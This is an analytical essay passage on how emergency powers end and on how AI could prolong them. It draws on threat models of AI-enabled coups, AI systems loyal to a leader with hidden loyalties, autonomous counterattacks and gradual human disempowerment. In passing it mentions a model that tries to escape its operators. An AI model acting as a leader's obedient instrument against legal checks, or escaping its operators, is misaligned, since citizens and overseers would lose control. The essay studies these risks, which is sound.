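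Indira Gandhi had the means to prolong the emergency, yet in January 1977 she called an election and released most of her opponents. In March she lost the election and her own seat, and her government revoked the emergency before she left office. The new parliament then set stronger limits on emergency rule than India had before the emergency. A 1978 amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, and required the cabinet's advice in writing. It also required parliament to approve an emergency by a special majority within a month, and again every six months. In 2017 the Supreme Court overruled its decision on the detainees.

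Historians still disagree about why Indira Gandhi called the 1977 election. She may have expected to win, since censorship had cut her off from honest reports of public opinion, or she may have wanted to restore her reputation as a democrat. Either way, the decision was hers, and a more cautious leader could have postponed the vote again. India shows that voters can still remove an executive who has disabled the courts and the legislature, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would have forced her to hold an election.

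The Covid-19 emergencies are a better test because there were so many. Around a hundred countries declared one in 2020, and most had ended theirs by the time the World Health Organization ended its own in May 2023. New Zealand's lasted seven weeks. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. Spain's parliament voted every two weeks on whether to extend the country's first emergency, which ended after 99 days. The government later got approval for another to run for six months, but the Constitutional Court ruled this unlawful because it left parliament too little control. The court also ruled, by six votes to five, that the general lockdown during the first emergency had gone beyond what the law allowed.

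About half of the American emergencies declared since 1979 are no longer in force. Some of those ended in name only. Presidents several times declared emergencies to keep export controls in force after the statute authorizing them had lapsed, and in 2019 Trump ended one terrorism emergency by moving its sanctions into another. Others ended after conditions in the country concerned had changed, including the emergencies over apartheid South Africa in 1991, Liberia in 2015 and Burundi in 2021. A limited emergency over Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks.

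So Posner and Vermeule are right that there is no general ratchet. Whether a power lasts depends partly on who bears the burden, as it did with wartime production controls and atomic secrecy after 1945. Covid restrictions kept nearly everyone at home, and almost all of them wanted the restrictions to end. Gandhi's emergency reached ordinary villagers through a campaign that sterilized about eight million people in a single year, often under pressure, and her party lost almost every seat in the northern states where the campaign had been harshest. The lasting powers fall on people with few votes or none: foreigners under American sanctions, suspects under French police controls, and migrants at the Hungarian border.

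Emergency measures can last even when the people they affect can vote. Purged Turkish teachers and judges and their families had votes, but they were a minority whom many other voters blamed for the coup attempt. American air passengers are among the largest and most vocal groups that any security measure affects, yet they had to remove their shoes at airport checkpoints for almost two decades.

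## How AI could change the way emergencies end

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack American infrastructure such as the power grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Defense Production Act and inherent constitutional authority. AI systems start monitoring all network traffic, screening financial transactions and checking whether infrastructure companies are complying. The crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the next emergency adds to it.

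Governments have kept emergency powers after a crisis many times without any help from AI. The lecture's new claim is that AI would make this the usual result. The full argument has five premises:

- AI keeps giving attackers new means, so the threat never clearly passes.
- Monitoring set up for the crisis costs little to keep running.
- The executive controls the evidence about whether the emergency is over, because the AI systems involved are hard to understand and the facts about them are classified.
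- Emergency rule has needed soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders, and AI could replace them.
- A state that depends less on its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to restore normal politics.

The premises about threats and monitoring are based largely on past observations, and the one about evidence is partly based on them. The last two are forecasts, drawn mainly from research on AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence. The argument does not need all five, since any one of them could make an emergency harder to end.

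Rozenshtein, an American law professor, has since joined Anthropic's technical staff, according to his profile at LawAI, a research institute. This may be relevant to readers, given the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

### A threat that does not pass

Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers have been limited mainly because emergencies were rare and came to an end. He thinks AI removes this limit because it helps attackers more than defenders. He also expects officials to treat competition with China as a permanent emergency that leaves no time for Congress to deliberate.

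The United States already has emergencies of this kind, including one over foreign cyberattacks that has been in force since April 2015. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), President Trump extended it for another year because the attacks "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat". President Biden had used the same emergency to regulate AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* records that his October 2023 order imposed reporting requirements covering foreigners who rent American computing power, including to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked that order in 2025 but left the emergency in force.

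Another emergency, which Biden declared in August 2023, concerns rival countries' progress in sensitive technologies, including artificial intelligence. Trump extended it this August on the grounds that these countries have "comprehensive, long-term strategies" for such technologies, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). It is hard to see what would count as the end of such a strategy. Later that month, Trump declared a new emergency over the electricity grid. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, reports that it lets the energy secretary block purchases of risky foreign equipment, which, according to the order, might contain "digital backdoors".

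These cases support the claim that technological threats can justify an emergency indefinitely, but they don't show that AI has changed anything, because American emergencies were never as temporary as the lecture implies. Truman's Korean War emergency long outlasted the fighting, and Rozenshtein himself counts more than 40 emergencies still in effect.

A lasting threat does not always produce a lasting emergency. Trump declared an emergency over foreign grid equipment in May 2020, and Biden let it lapse a year later, although the foreign threat to the grid remained. The emergencies that persist mostly restrict dealings with foreigners. A president who wanted to keep broad powers over Americans could cite the same threats, but many more people would have reason to object.

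### Monitoring that costs little to keep

Rozenshtein gives examples of how cheap monitoring has become. With Project Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to analyse video, 20 people can do work that used to take 2,000. The organization that polices American stockbrokers runs 600 billion transactions a day through its algorithms. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda that followed the lecture, asks what reforms the country would need if the cost of automated intelligence work approached zero.

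AI could help emergency programmes outlast the emergency by making them cheaper to run. A government has to defend the cost of 2,000 analysts in every budget, but if software let 20 analysts do the same work, the programme could go unnoticed for years. Software can also be hard to undo. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that rules for AI often arrive only after early design choices have had wide effects that are difficult to reverse.

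Surveillance outlasted crises well before modern AI. In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some of Americans' international communications without a warrant and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. He renewed the order about every 45 days. In 2008, Congress passed a law that gave a version of the interception a lasting legal basis, subject to periodic renewal.

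That history also suggests that cost matters less than the argument implies. The NSA's programme continued despite being expensive, as did the fusion centres, whose budget nobody could determine. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 after a leak, a public debate and the government's defeat in court. Legislators can ban a cheap programme as easily as an expensive one if they know about it.

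The 48-hour example also has a legal gap. IEEPA expressly withholds any power to regulate personal communications, and the Defense Production Act covers production and supply. Monitoring all network traffic would therefore need another statute, the cooperation of the companies that run the networks, or a claim of inherent authority like the one the Supreme Court rejected when Truman seized the steel mills. Bush's programme shows that a president might do it anyway, and that a court might not hear about it for years.

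How long the monitoring lasted would depend largely on what the government did with the information. Rozenshtein also warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects every breach of every rule and officials no longer have to choose which cases to pursue. If a government fined everyone who broke an emergency limit on cash withdrawals, it would soon create the kind of broad opposition that helped to end Covid restrictions. Monitoring that only collected data would annoy fewer people and could last longer, as could strict enforcement against people who cannot vote. The lecture's example of perfect enforcement is a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa.

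### Who can tell that the emergency is over

Suppose Congress is debating whether to end a cyber emergency, and the administration replies that its AI systems still detect hostile activity every night. Most members could not see the data because it is classified. Those who could might not be able to tell why the systems had classed the activity as hostile. Rozenshtein calls this the "double black box", the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term for AI that is both hard to understand and hidden by national security secrecy.

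Rozenshtein imagines a foreign military's AI probing the control systems of the East Coast's electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system detects the probing in 30 milliseconds, estimates a 99.7 percent probability that it is preparation for an attack, and launches a counterattack under authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes, the counterattack has disrupted the foreign military's networks. The president hears about it over breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from CNN. Nobody outside the executive branch could easily check the 99.7 percent estimate, and the counterattack might provoke the next emergency. Rozenshtein adds that a president's own AI systems might soon help decide what counts as an emergency.

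O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI could also reduce another source of evidence, disclosures by people inside the government. Such disclosures revealed the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the NSA programmes that Edward Snowden exposed. Bush's warrantless surveillance became public in December 2005 because several officials, including a Justice Department lawyer named Thomas Tamm, spoke to the *New York Times*. An AI system that handles secrets will be built to keep them, so officials may prefer to give it their most controversial work.

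Governments have long kept secrets, and it is well established that what an AI model does is hard to explain. But the claim that governments will rely on such models to decide whether an emergency should continue is still a forecast.

The premise also exaggerates how much of the evidence only the executive can see. In the summer of 2026, AI companies knew far more than the government about what their models had done. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June executive order directed agencies, including the NSA, to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. Under such a framework, officials see what the companies agree to show them. Customers can also tell for themselves when electricity or payment services return after an attack. The executive's control of the evidence matters most for threats that only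 its own systems can detect.

An AI model's opacity can also hurt a government that has to justify declaring an emergency. The Canadian judges who ruled against the 2022 emergency wanted good reasons for it, and an official who could offer only a model's 99.7 percent confidence would have had trouble persuading them. American courts would offer less protection against unjustified emergencies, since they often decline to examine whether an emergency exists.

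### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got past them to vote 190–0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The court credited the speed of the vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

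Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that even dictators depend on other people. A dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and each of these groups can refuse to help. If AI systems could do all that work and were loyal to the leader personally, the leader might need nobody's consent.

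A leader could bring in such systems during an emergency. Forethought expects less scrutiny during a crisis and warns that a head of state might rapidly deploy AI under emergency powers. If that happened, the deployment would remove some of the people who could later help end the emergency.

According to O'Keefe and colleagues, human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders because the law protects them from dismissal for refusing, a later president could have them prosecuted for complying, and they have consciences. An AI system has none of these reasons unless somebody builds in a substitute, and by default its designers will probably aim for obedience.

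Bush's surveillance programme shows that officials who refuse to cooperate can force a president to find a better legal basis for surveillance, even if they don't stop it for long. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, would not certify that the programme was lawful. Bush renewed it without him, but stopped the bulk collection of internet records when Comey and the director of the FBI prepared to resign. The collection resumed that July under a court order.

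Forethought says its scenarios depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, including AI that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. AI has improved a lot since then, but armies and police forces still consist mostly of people.

Some conditions for weaker resistance already exist in the civil service. Rozenshtein recounts that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump created to cut spending, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. He argues that the same technology could rate employees' loyalty from their messages. A government could then identify reluctant officials and dismiss or reassign them, even without AI that could do their jobs.

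Officials are also losing legal protection against dismissal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court ruled in June that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, and how the administration has reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. Over the same period, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which only 445 were "high-impact". The total is weak evidence of how many officials AI has replaced.

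Replacing people with AI may make less difference than the argument implies, for two reasons. First, people often obey, as when Turkish officials carried out the purges of 2016 and American soldiers moved Japanese Americans into camps. Second, AI systems could turn out to be better at refusing than frightened conscripts. Forethought expects considerable pressure to make government AI follow the law, not just its leaders' instructions.

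However, a system that follows the law might offer little protection in a lawfully declared emergency. A valid declaration makes lawful many orders that would normally be unlawful, so an AI system would have no legal ground for refusing them. Forethought notes that in a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is. The soldiers in Seoul did not have to settle that question because they could carry out their orders slowly.

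### Work, taxes and bargaining power

Ordinary people can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike and uncooperative officials defeated them within five days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that dependence on citizens has done as much as elections, and perhaps more, to keep states responsive to them. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their political rights.

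If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded this way would lose less by prolonging an emergency, because strikes would do less damage and a fall in household incomes would hardly affect its revenue.

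Public payments might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people came to depend on the state for their income, the state would gain economic leverage over them. If a president declared an emergency over mass unemployment, for instance, the payments households lived on might depend on emergency orders. Many voters would then have a reason to want the emergency to continue, at least until the legislature passed a permanent replacement.

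This premise is a forecast about a slower change than the other premises describe. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. The country would still need its workers and taxpayers in an emergency that began next year, though it might not in one that began much later.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Other political scientists disagree, especially about the decades since the 1970s. Governments court voters who contribute little work or income tax, such as pensioners, because their votes count as much as anyone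 else's. A government's economic dependence on its citizens may therefore matter most where elections are already weak.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* also questions the larger theory of gradual disempowerment, pointing out that its scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People who saw this happening might interrupt that progress by voting for limits on AI, going on strike while strikes still worked, or sabotaging data centres. However, sabotage could also give a government grounds to declare another emergency.

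### Better defence and faster repair

AI could also make emergencies shorter or less common. Research on cyberattacks is the best place to look for evidence, because attackers and defenders can use much the same AI.

The evidence from contests between AI systems is fairly encouraging. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54.3 percent of the vulnerabilities and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. When the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, neither side had a statistically significant lead. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that two security firms found AI models often fall for decoys and are better at breaking into a network than at the later stages of an attack.

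Real organizations may not do as well. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Even so, by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The situation looked worse in November. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the specialist firms he called for help were at capacity. One weekend is weak evidence of a lasting trend, but it makes the lack of a comparable rise in attacks by September less reassuring.

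Mathematical models help to explain why it matters whether both sides use AI. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces (2026)* models software flaws as a queue, in which they arrive and wait until somebody fixes them. The average number of open flaws stays the same if AI makes both attack and defence four times faster, but rises sharply if only the attackers use AI. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces (2026)* adds that defenders have to find flaws quickly as well as patch them. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching but discovery can't keep up, and the number of successful exploits grows without limit.

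Even if defence catches up on average, some organizations will lag behind. *Sovereign by necessity? (2026)* describes underfunded organizations with old computer systems that cannot use AI defences against better-equipped attackers. A president who wanted to extend an emergency could nearly always point to a vulnerable hospital or small-town water company. But better defence would reduce the number of serious attacks, which might matter more, since a government needs a trigger before it can take new powers.

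Faster repair could help for the same reason. In the invented case of the payment network, two days passed between the failure and the declaration. If AI had helped the engineers find the fault on the first night, there might have been no declaration. Hugging Face stopped July's break-in with the help of its own AI agents before any government had to step in.

Resolving a crisis quickly helps much less once a government has declared an emergency. In Rozenshtein's example, the crisis lasts only 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. A quick recovery removes one argument for keeping the emergency powers, but the government can still credit those powers for its speed.

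### AI for legislatures and courts

Caputo argues that AI could make government much easier to check. Judges and legislators have small staffs and little technical training, so they tend to examine whether an agency followed the right procedure instead of whether its decision made sense. AI could search huge records for them, translate technical material and identify the assumptions behind a decision at low cost.

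Caputo's analysis covers ordinary regulation, but its distinctions also apply to emergencies. AI would probably help most with large numbers of similar decisions. If a government froze ten thousand bank accounts, a court could use AI to review them all and count how many were frozen by mistake. AI would help somewhat with technical claims, such as whether a model had really tried to escape its operators. It should not decide whether the remaining danger justifies the loss of liberty. Caputo warns that leaving such value judgments to an AI system would make a political choice look neutral.

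Courts and legislators would need access to the records first. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the executive's AI systems could report automatically to congressional committees or comply with subpoenas and court orders without further instruction, and whether other AI systems could audit them without revealing secrets. Nobody has yet shown that such arrangements would work or that a president would accept them.

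Lack of information is only part of the problem. Congress had the facts about the border wall emergency but could not end it over the president's veto. Better analysis might persuade a few more senators, but it would not change the number of votes needed. Rozenshtein concedes that Congress and the courts could understand AI well and still defer to the executive. AI would probably make the most difference where the legislature or courts already have the power to end an emergency and lack only the facts.

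### The companies' veto

A president who wanted to use AI to run an emergency would currently depend on private companies for the best models and many of the data centres. The companies can write limits into their contracts and refuse to remove them, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Forethought thinks such terms are useful partly because a government cannot change them on its own. It also recommends that governments buy AI for military systems from several independent suppliers. A president who lost one supplier could then turn to the others, but no single company could build a hidden loyalty into the whole force.

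This check already exists, unlike the loyal robot armies in the scenarios, but it has a serious gap because a company cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein notes that the model used on federal employees' emails was Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public, so Meta could not stop this use. Downloadable models are usually some months behind the best ones, but sorting emails or scanning bank transfers does not require the best model.

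AI companies are also few, and they want government contracts. In Seoul, thousands of soldiers and police could each decide how hard to try to carry out orders. If AI systems did their work, the decision might fall to a handful of executives, and a president would need to win over or replace only one supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues call AI a centralizing technology because data centres and model weights are easier to control than the skills of millions of people. Voters did not choose those executives, so a company that blocked an emergency order might be protecting the constitution or only its own business, and the public could struggle to tell which.

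## How often emergencies damage democracy, with a worked estimate

Canada's 2022 emergency lasted nine days, while Turkey's 2016 emergency lasted two years and helped to produce an executive presidency. To learn which outcome is more typical, researchers have to count ordinary emergencies as well as notorious ones. In the best-known attempt, *Autocratization by Decree*, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

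The figure was 59 percent in an earlier edition of the study. Lührmann and Rooney described the method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They used ratings from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg research institute that asks thousands of experts to assess countries' democratic institutions. From these ratings, they identified 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They matched the cases with records of declared emergencies from two sources, then compared democracies with and without an emergency, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

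The earlier edition covered "virtually all democracies" and the later one covered 60, which is a likely reason for the different figure. With only 54 declines, reclassifying one could also change the result about as much as it changed between editions, so neither figure is precise. For example, suppose that democracies spent a fifth of their time under emergencies. If 15 of the 54 declines happened during an emergency, the raw rate of decline would be 54 percent higher than in normal times. If 16 did, it would be 68 percent higher.

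### What "75 percent more likely" means

The 75 percent figure is relative, so estimating the added risk requires a baseline. If a democracy has a 4 percent chance of declining in a normal year, an emergency that makes decline 75 percent more likely raises that chance to 7 percent. Over three years, the chance of decline is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent, in normal times and 1 − 0.93³, or 19.6 percent, in an emergency. Out of 100 such democracies, about 20 would decline during a three-year emergency instead of about 12, and the other 80 would not.

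The 4 percent is an assumption, and probably a high one for a healthy democracy. Fifty-four declines in 43 years come to about 1.3 a year, or roughly 2 percent of 60 democracies each year. If we start from 2 percent instead, an emergency would raise the three-year risk from about 6 percent to about 10 percent.

The words "more likely" are also slightly ambiguous, because they could refer to probabilities or to odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 4 percent is the same as odds of 4 to 96. Statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes often produce odds, but Lührmann and Rooney did not mention odds in their 2019 account, so they were probably comparing probabilities. If they were comparing odds, the yearly risk in the example would rise from 4 percent to 6.8 percent instead of 7. That difference is negligible, but it would be larger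 for a common outcome. A 30 percent risk would rise to 52.5 percent if they were comparing probabilities, and to 43 percent if they were comparing odds.

Lührmann and Rooney also found that 86 percent of the democracies that declined during an emergency ended up collapsing. Most emergencies do not lead to a decline, so the overall risk of collapse in an emergency is much lower. In the example with a 19.6 percent risk of decline, about 17 democracies in a hundred would collapse. Emergencies may not explain much of the 86 percent, because about four in five of all democracies that begin to decline eventually collapse.

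### Cause or symptom

Governments usually declare emergencies because something has gone wrong, and whatever went wrong may damage democracy by itself. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may be quicker to declare an emergency. In either case, emergencies and democratic decline would be correlated even if the emergency powers did no harm.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be even when emergencies don't change the risk of decline. Fragile democracies account for 500 years of government, with a 10 percent risk of decline each year, and sturdy ones account for 1,500 years, with a 2 percent risk. The fragile democracies spend 30 percent of their years under an emergency and the sturdy ones 10 percent. The expected result is 18 declines in 300 emergency years, a rate of 6 percent, and 62 declines in 1,700 normal years, a rate of 3.6 percent. Decline is about 65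 percent more common in emergency years only because more of those years come from fragile democracies.

Poor and unequal democracies tend to be more fragile, so controlling for wealth and inequality would remove part of this illusion. Those controls don't measure a leader's intentions, however.

The early Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how much fragility matters, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 180 countries from January to June 2020 and found that about half declared an emergency, and that weaker democracies did so more often. According to the University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave*, a country was also more likely to declare an emergency if others in its region had done so. Fragile democracies therefore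 seem to be overrepresented among those that declare emergencies, as in the invented example.

Natural disasters offer another test, because leaders don't choose when they happen. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over human-caused domestic events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not.

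*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. The study compared each country with its own average over time, after removing each year's worldwide changes. Democratic institutions weakened when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest. Emergencies over terrorism made no difference, and those over natural disasters coincided with improvements.

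Rydén and colleagues found that flood emergencies went with an improvement of about 0.22 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, but this doesn't show that such emergencies are good for democracy. Having at least one disaster in a year went with an improvement of only 0.013, and a gap that large suggests that a few unusual cases account for the larger figure. Their sample also includes dictatorships, which have more room to improve.

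Still, if emergency powers did damage regardless of why the emergency was declared, emergencies over natural disasters should do harm too, yet they have a good record. One explanation is that in the other cases, the original crisis or the leader's motives cause most of the damage. Another is that the powers differ. A ban on public meetings is much more useful against the opposition than an order to evacuate a valley. The studies can't separate these explanations.

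By contrast, IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* reports that repeated natural disasters can cause democratic backsliding, especially in states that respond poorly to people's grievances. The researchers mainly blame emergency measures, which can be hard to reverse and can make limits on freedom routine. This is consistent with the other findings if a single disaster does little harm to democracy but a series of them keeps a weak government under emergency rule for years.

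75 percent is probably too high an estimate of the average effect of emergencies on democracy, although it could be too low for an emergency aimed at protesters. An AI incident might resemble a natural disaster if the government did not blame its opponents for it. Mass unemployment would be more worrying if it led to large demonstrations and the government declared an emergency over them.

### Whether the rules make a difference

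About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain rules for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index of how much power such rules give a government. The index covers what can justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the measures are legal, who holds the powers and what the powers are.

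Constitutional rules on emergencies have loosened in some respects and tightened in others. Among constitutions with emergency rules, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017. Over the same period, the share that required someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 percent. Only about 8 percent named an economic emergency as a valid reason in 2017, so most governments that wanted to declare an emergency over mass unemployment would have to use a broader category, such as general danger.

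Bjørnskov and Voigt sorted the emergency rules in 351 past and present constitutions into six families and found preliminary evidence that the families have different consequences. In related work, they found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and their best explanation was that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power.

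The index covers only the text of constitutions, not statutes, which is a serious limitation for forecasting American politics. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, introduced a separate dataset of the formal rules in every democracy from 1800 to 2012. It goes back much further than the index, so researchers can compare a country before and after it changed its rules.

Governments also declare emergencies unlawfully. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations and classes 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because the requirement gives governments one more rule to break. If so, counting unlawful emergencies would make countries with strict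 constitutions look worse than countries whose constitutions place few limits on their leaders.

Peltz's results suggest that enforcing emergency rules matters as well as drafting them. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and certain designs of emergency rules. Strong courts and oppositions are probably also signs of a healthy democracy, so here too it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the rules.

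### The Covid-19 forecast

In April 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding*, a paper by V-Dem researchers (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020), rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline from the pandemic, 34 at medium risk and 47 at low risk. It treated another 25 as closed autocracies, which had little democracy to lose.

They looked for nine violations of democratic standards, including expanded powers with no end date or oversight, restrictions on the media and disproportionate limits on the legislature. A single severe violation put a country in the high-risk group. They also raised a country's risk rating by one level if its democracy had declined substantially over the previous ten years. V-Dem counted 26 countries with such a decline, among them the United States, Poland and Turkey.

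V-Dem then tracked governments' behaviour until June 2021.

| Number of countries | No violations | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| April to June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |
| Worst level reached at any time | 13 | 30 | 57 | 44 |

*COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 30 of the 44 countries that had major violations at some point were autocracies. The number of major violators halved within a year. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2021* concluded that most democracies had acted responsibly.

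The violations also did less harm to democracy than the forecast implied. In *State of the world 2020*, Hellmeier, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that the pandemic's direct effects on liberal democracy were limited in its first year, but warned that the longer-term effects could be worse. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. Between January and August 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

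We can't tell whether the forecast was wrong, because "high risk" is not a probability and the forecast had no deadline. If Lührmann and colleagues had given each of the 48 countries a 30 percent chance of substantial decline by the end of 2021, anyone could have checked whether about 14 of them declined. Publicity about the violations may also have persuaded some governments to stop. We can't tell from the follow-up data either, because V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* indices measure violations and the risk they pose, not how democratic a country is.

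The worst declines in democracy in 2021 happened in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, and *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* attributes none of them to the pandemic. But emergency powers played a part in two of them, and anyone looking only at emergencies declared over Covid-19 would have missed both. Myanmar's generals declared a one-year state of emergency when they seized power in February, and Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, used an emergency clause in the constitution to suspend parliament in July.

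### A worked estimate for AI crises

An event tree splits a chain of events into steps to estimate how likely the whole chain is. For an AI crisis there are three steps: a trigger occurs, the government responds with emergency rule, and the emergency rule does lasting damage to democracy. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the three probabilities.

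The next table uses invented inputs for the United States over the next five years. In it, "lasting damage" means consolidation.

| Trigger | Chance of the trigger | Chance of emergency rule, given the trigger | Chance of lasting damage, given emergency rule | Chance of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Arms-race scare | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5.0% |
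| Mass unemployment | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.8% |

In 30 of 100 imagined futures, a serious AI incident happens. The government resorts to emergency rule in 12 of those 30, and the damage to democracy lasts in three of those 12.

Adding the probabilities of the three paths gives 9.8 percent, but this double-counts futures in which more than one path leads to lasting damage. If the paths are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.982, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent.

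An estimate means little until the forecaster has defined the events. "The United States declares a national emergency over AI" is ambiguous, because the emergency that President Biden declared in 2023 over rival countries' technology already mentions AI. A better test would be an order, issued under a declared national emergency, that compels American companies or residents to do something because of an AI crisis. An incident could count if it caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. Mass unemployment could be defined as an unemployment rate of at least 10 percent. An arms-race scare is the hardest to define, but it could count if the president cited a rival's AI progress as the reason for the order.

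"Nationalization" also needs a definition. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel without taking control. Forecasters who disagree about whether a similar stake in an AI laboratory would count as nationalization could give very different probabilities even if they expect the same events.

### Checking the inputs

American history provides a rough check on the unemployment path. Since monthly records began in 1948, unemployment has reached 10 percent in three periods: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. Three times in nearly eight decades suggests a chance of about 18 percent in any five years, close to the invented 15 percent. But in none of those periods did a president respond to unemployment by ruling through emergency powers. The closest case was Trump's benefit order in 2020. Assuming a 30 percent chance of emergency rule therefore requires a reason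 to think AI unemployment would be different, perhaps because the jobs would not come back.

The best statistic on how often a trigger leads to emergency rule is that about half of states declared an emergency in early 2020. It comes from a single, very large crisis that frightened almost everyone at once. It also includes many declarations that did little more than release money or staff.

The table's chances of lasting damage, 25 and 40 percent, look high next to the historical record. Lührmann and Rooney's result implies a three-year risk of about 10 to 20 percent, depending on how safe the country was beforehand. Someone could defend the higher figures by arguing that AI makes emergencies harder to end, but parts of that argument are also forecasts.

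The historical risk also includes declines that would have happened without any emergency. In the example with a 4 percent yearly risk, three years of emergency rule raise the chance of decline from 11.5 to 19.6 percent, so the emergency adds about 8 percentage points. Using 8 percent as the last input in all three paths lowers the total from 9.5 percent to about 2.3 percent. This lower figure is a better estimate of the harm an AI emergency would cause, but it still assumes that the whole statistical link between emergencies and decline is causal.

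### Which input matters most

The steps in a path are multiplied together, so halving any one step halves that path's contribution to the total. For instance, halving any of the three inputs for the arms-race scare cuts the total from 9.5 to 7.1 percent. Inputs that affect several paths and are most uncertain given the evidence therefore deserve the most attention.

The chance of lasting damage is uncertain in all three paths. Here is the total when that chance is the same for every trigger and the other inputs stay as they were:

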